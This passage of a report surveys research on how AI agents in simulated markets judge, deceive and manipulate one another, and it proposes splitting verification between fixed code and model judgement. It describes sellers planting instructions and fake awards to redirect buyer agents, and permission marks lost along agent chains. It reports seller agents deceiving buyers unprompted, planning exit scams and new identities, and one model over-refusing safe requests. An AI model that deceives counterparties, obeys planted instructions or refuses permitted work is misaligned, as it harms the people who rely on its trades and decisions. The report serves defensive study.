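Mao and colleagues also tried three remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, with three sets of supporting software. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures but reduced the harm at the end of the task in only one of the three set-ups. Proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three, in one case from a score of 17.6 to 24.1. The researchers attribute this to the proof making the label more persuasive. The proof established which model a helper ran, but MiniMax-M3 treated it as if it also established that the helper was safe.

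The helpers worked inside one user's system, so this was not a first meeting between agents in an open market. But a seller's profile has the same kind of label, and the buyer's agent could make the same mistake with a valid company credential.

### How an unverified claim becomes a fact

The buyer's agent may consist of several programs. One reads the seller's messages, another summarises them, a third stores notes and a fourth approves the payment. The fourth may never receive the seller's original messages.

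*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied what happens to a claim as it passes along such a chain. The September 2026 experiments used 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, that would be acceptable only with verified permission. In one version, the approving model read that a planning agent had said the action was authorised, and this claim was marked "UNVERIFIED". In another, it read only that the action was authorised. The table gives approval rates for five of the eleven models.

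| Approving model | No claim of permission | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Four of these models heeded the mark while it was visible, but Qwen2.5-3B approved almost everything once it was shown any claim of permission, even one marked unverified.

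The mark can be lost without an attacker removing it. When Hu had ordinary models shorten notes for storage, the notes lost the mark's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Summaries lost it in 10% to 13% of cases. In a complete chain with a summariser and a memory program, three models responsible for approving actions accepted 57% to 81% of the risky ones, compared with 5% or less when the mark reached them intact.

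The mark also made Qwen2.5-14B refuse safe requests. The model refused all 16 when the mark was visible and none after the chain had removed it. The mark made the model more cautious about everything, but no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

Most of the eleven models were small or old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best current models. But the largest shift was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most recent model tested. Telling the approving models to reject unverified permission worked for some, but others refused legitimate requests or stayed vulnerable.

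Hu recommends keeping a claim's status attached to it as a separate piece of data. Suppose the seller writes "our lawyers have checked the licence" and this is summarized as "licensed dataset". From the summary alone, the program that approves the payment would treat the seller's claim as a fact. A status field that only a checking program can change would still mark the claim as "unproven", the term used in Proof-Carrying Messages.

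### Behaviour in simulated markets

In simulated markets, agents have to judge sellers that gain by deceiving them. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 100 agents trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. It then put one of five models in charge of 20 of those agents for another week, using the same 20 each time, with ordinary instructions, deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

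Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals, both sides confirmed a completed sale although the item was missing or in worse condition than the seller had said. When the sellers were told to exploit others, that share rose to 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The average agent's simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling items it had never had.

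These figures partly reflect the market's rules, because buyers couldn't inspect shipped goods before confirming a sale. Still, they are a warning that a platform's count of a seller's completed sales may include sales of goods that never existed.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and the sellers cheated without being told to. A seller earned $4 by making and selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. Buyers could see ratings, but new ratings took time to appear. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted, every seller showed an intention to cheat shortly before leaving the market, and 63.4% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Economic theory predicts these strategies when sellers can easily change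 identities and know their last sale is near.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers successfully challenge a share *q* of false claims, a cheat earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average. When *q* is above one quarter, that is less than the $4 an honest seller earns. Sales of misdescribed goods fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to about 462.

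This result is tentative because there were only five runs of each kind, and the number of bad sales varied widely between them. When the researchers simulated a price war, warrants made little difference (8.0 bad sales with them and 9.8 without). GPT-4o is an old model, so the simulation is better evidence about the value of deposits than about how often current sellers would cheat.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) looked more closely at how buyers reason, using GPT-5.1. In its market, a customer has a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer.

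In one version, the customer can see which treatment it received, so the seller has to charge the matching price. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one earns 1 on the cheap one and 3 on the expensive one, so it gains by giving everybody the expensive one. A seller that charges 3 and 7 earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to lie. Customers could therefore tell from the prices which sellers to trust, but the GPT-5.1 customers mostly looked at whether prices were low and ignored what the seller would earn from each treatment.

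When customers and sellers met only once, most of these markets failed. They worked when sellers were liable for fixing the problem or were instructed to value everyone's total gain. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers bought, but sellers without such instructions kept cheating. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty. In similar experiments with people, reputation helped more reliably.

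A buyer's agent that reasoned this way would see a cleaned dataset at $700 as a better deal than one at $1,000. It might not ask how a seller who spends $600 on cleaning could make a living by charging $700.

### Fake awards, invented reviews and the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Microsoft study, found some of the same weaknesses. In its simulated markets for restaurants and building contractors, customers' agents searched for businesses, talked to the businesses' agents and paid one business. In one experiment, a business used its description to try to manipulate the customers' agents. It falsely claimed awards such as a Michelin listing, invented thousands of satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at its competitors, or planted instructions to choose it.

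Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but Gemini was vulnerable to the stronger planted instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when given planted instructions. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also sent it payments in response to fake awards and invented reviews.

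Every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted the lies best, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A fraudster could therefore gain a large advantage by replying faster than honest sellers.

When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

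Newer models seem better at resisting crude lies. GPT-5.5, for example, rejected every false claim about a competitor in the software-package experiment. It is less clear whether newer models still take the first offer. TrustFork suggests that a strong current model can put too much weight on a familiar name even when it would ignore a fake award.

Friendly conversation can also make a model easier to persuade. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues had pairs of agents make small talk for three exchanges before one tried to change the other's mind on a disputed question. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The small talk was unrelated to the question and the arguments stayed the same, but persuasion rates rose by an average of 15 to 18 percentage points.

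The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure trust between partners. Conditions that raised the models' stated trust didn't reliably make them easier to persuade or more willing to invest money with the other agent, and sometimes had the opposite effect. A company therefore can't find out how vulnerable its agent is to a seller by asking the agent how much it trusts that seller.

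### Learning whom to trust from experience

Large models can learn a lot about an agent's reliability from its past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (January 2026) gave models a hard question, along with four other agents' answers to that question and to five earlier ones. One of the four agents was much more reliable than the rest, and the most capable models identified it more than 85% of the time. The large models in the study included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

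Small models learned less when their training rewarded only correct final answers. Zhou and colleagues showed this in a simpler test using two other agents, one always right and one always wrong. In the last round they swapped the two, so that a model relying on the agents' past answers would choose the wrong one. A small Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had mostly ignored the agents' records and judged the answers themselves. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

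The researchers addressed this by separating the two tasks. The model first read only the record and wrote a profile of each agent, then used the profiles to answer the new question. On 40 difficult science questions where three of the four agents were deceptive, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%.

Relying on an agent's record is risky because a reliable agent can suddenly give a wrong answer. When this happened, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with this method fell by more than 40%. A data seller could exploit this reliance by doing well on small orders in order to cheat on a $1,000 one.

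At first contact, the buyer has no record of its own, so it has to rely on other agents' opinions. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that the best combinations of model and prompt were nearly 100% accurate on the basic properties of trust. It was harder for them to work out how trust passes along a chain of acquaintances and to combine several opinions. A buyer needs both abilities to use a reference from an agent it doesn't know.

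Agents have also started keeping such records outside experiments with right answers. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), six agents with long-term memories ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. One agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, received an unsolicited email containing an access key for an online service and ran a command with the key before checking who had sent it. Afterwards, the agents began storing a trust level for each contact and checking whether something had worked instead of accepting a claim that it had. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for small jobs, the others received a warning.

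This is encouraging, but it is anecdotal evidence from six agents. Masumori and colleagues don't report how often the trust levels were right, and people repaired the agents and changed their software during the run. The agents also learned to be careful only after a mistake. A buyer's agent that learns this way may lose the full price of a $1,000 purchase before it becomes careful.

### What developers tell their models

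Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the model's principals from everyone else. When Claude acts for a buyer, the seller's agent isn't one of its principals, so Claude should treat that agent's instructions as information and need not follow them. Claude should normally be courteous to other agents, but it may be suspicious of any that turn out to be hostile. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat this only as a report that somebody approved the action.

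In the chain of command set out in OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's rules come before the developer's instructions, which come before the user's. Text in web pages, files and tool results has no authority by default. If a seller's profile contains an instruction to skip the sample and pay at once, the buyer's agent should treat it as suspicious information about the profile rather than follow it.

These rules establish whose instructions a model should follow, but they help much less with deciding whose statements to believe, which was the problem in most of the experiments. The orchestrators in TrustFork found the risky helper's advice credible; they weren't obeying it. The rule on passed-on approvals addresses the problem Hu studied, but a model can apply it only if the note it receives still identifies who gave the approval.

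### Fixed checks or the model's judgement?

One response to these results is to have ordinary code do the verification instead of the model. Code can check a signature, an expiry date, a file's hash or a spending limit, and small talk won't change the result. Written instructions to a model are less dependable. Hu's approving models responded differently to the same instruction. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) similarly notes that telling a seller's agent to be honest in a prompt doesn't guarantee honesty, and that the prompt's effect varies with the model and the wording.

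Yu, who works for the company Springbrand, proposes that marketplaces use a fixed penalty instead. The rule ignores complaints up to a normal background level, which protects honest sellers. When complaints exceed that level, it reduces the seller's reputation and sales. The penalty is larger for sellers with better reputations, because buyers check their claims less. The marketplace doesn't need to know whether a particular claim was true.

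Code can apply only the tests that somebody wrote in advance. It can't detect from an unusual licence that the seller has no right to resell the data, or determine that a test on English addresses is weak evidence of performance on Japanese ones. A rule that accepts any valid company credential will accept one from a company that a fraudster set up yesterday for $300.

Compulsory checks can be wasteful or harmful. A rule to test every partner would have been wrong in 32 of Chu and Huang's 74 scenarios about testing. In TrustFork, forcing a check before each action improved six of eight measures in two of the set-ups but worsened six of eight in the third. In that set-up, the software often failed to return the helpers' answers to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator often had too little evidence to check against.

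The experiments therefore support dividing the work between code and the model. Code should do the checks that have a definite answer and report exactly what each one established, for example "this key belongs to this company; data quality not tested". The wording should be this narrow because of what happened when TrustFork proved its labels genuine. The model can then choose what further evidence to request, interpret it and estimate how likely the seller is to be honest.

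Code can also apply the model's estimate. If the model puts the probability that a seller is honest at 0.75, a program can refuse to pay $1,000 in advance, which requires 0.80, but allow half in advance, which requires 0.67. The program would still allow the full payment if a friendly seller talked the model into an estimate of 0.85. A limit that doesn't depend on the estimate protects against this. If the code never releases more than $100 before a piece of the file passes its test, a completely deceived model can lose only $100 at a time.

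The safest arrangement lets the model refuse a deal or ask for more evidence, but doesn't let it skip a check that the code requires. This arrangement is better at preventing the company from losing its $1,000 than at securing its $250 gain, because most of the models that Chu and Huang tested already bought more protection than they needed.
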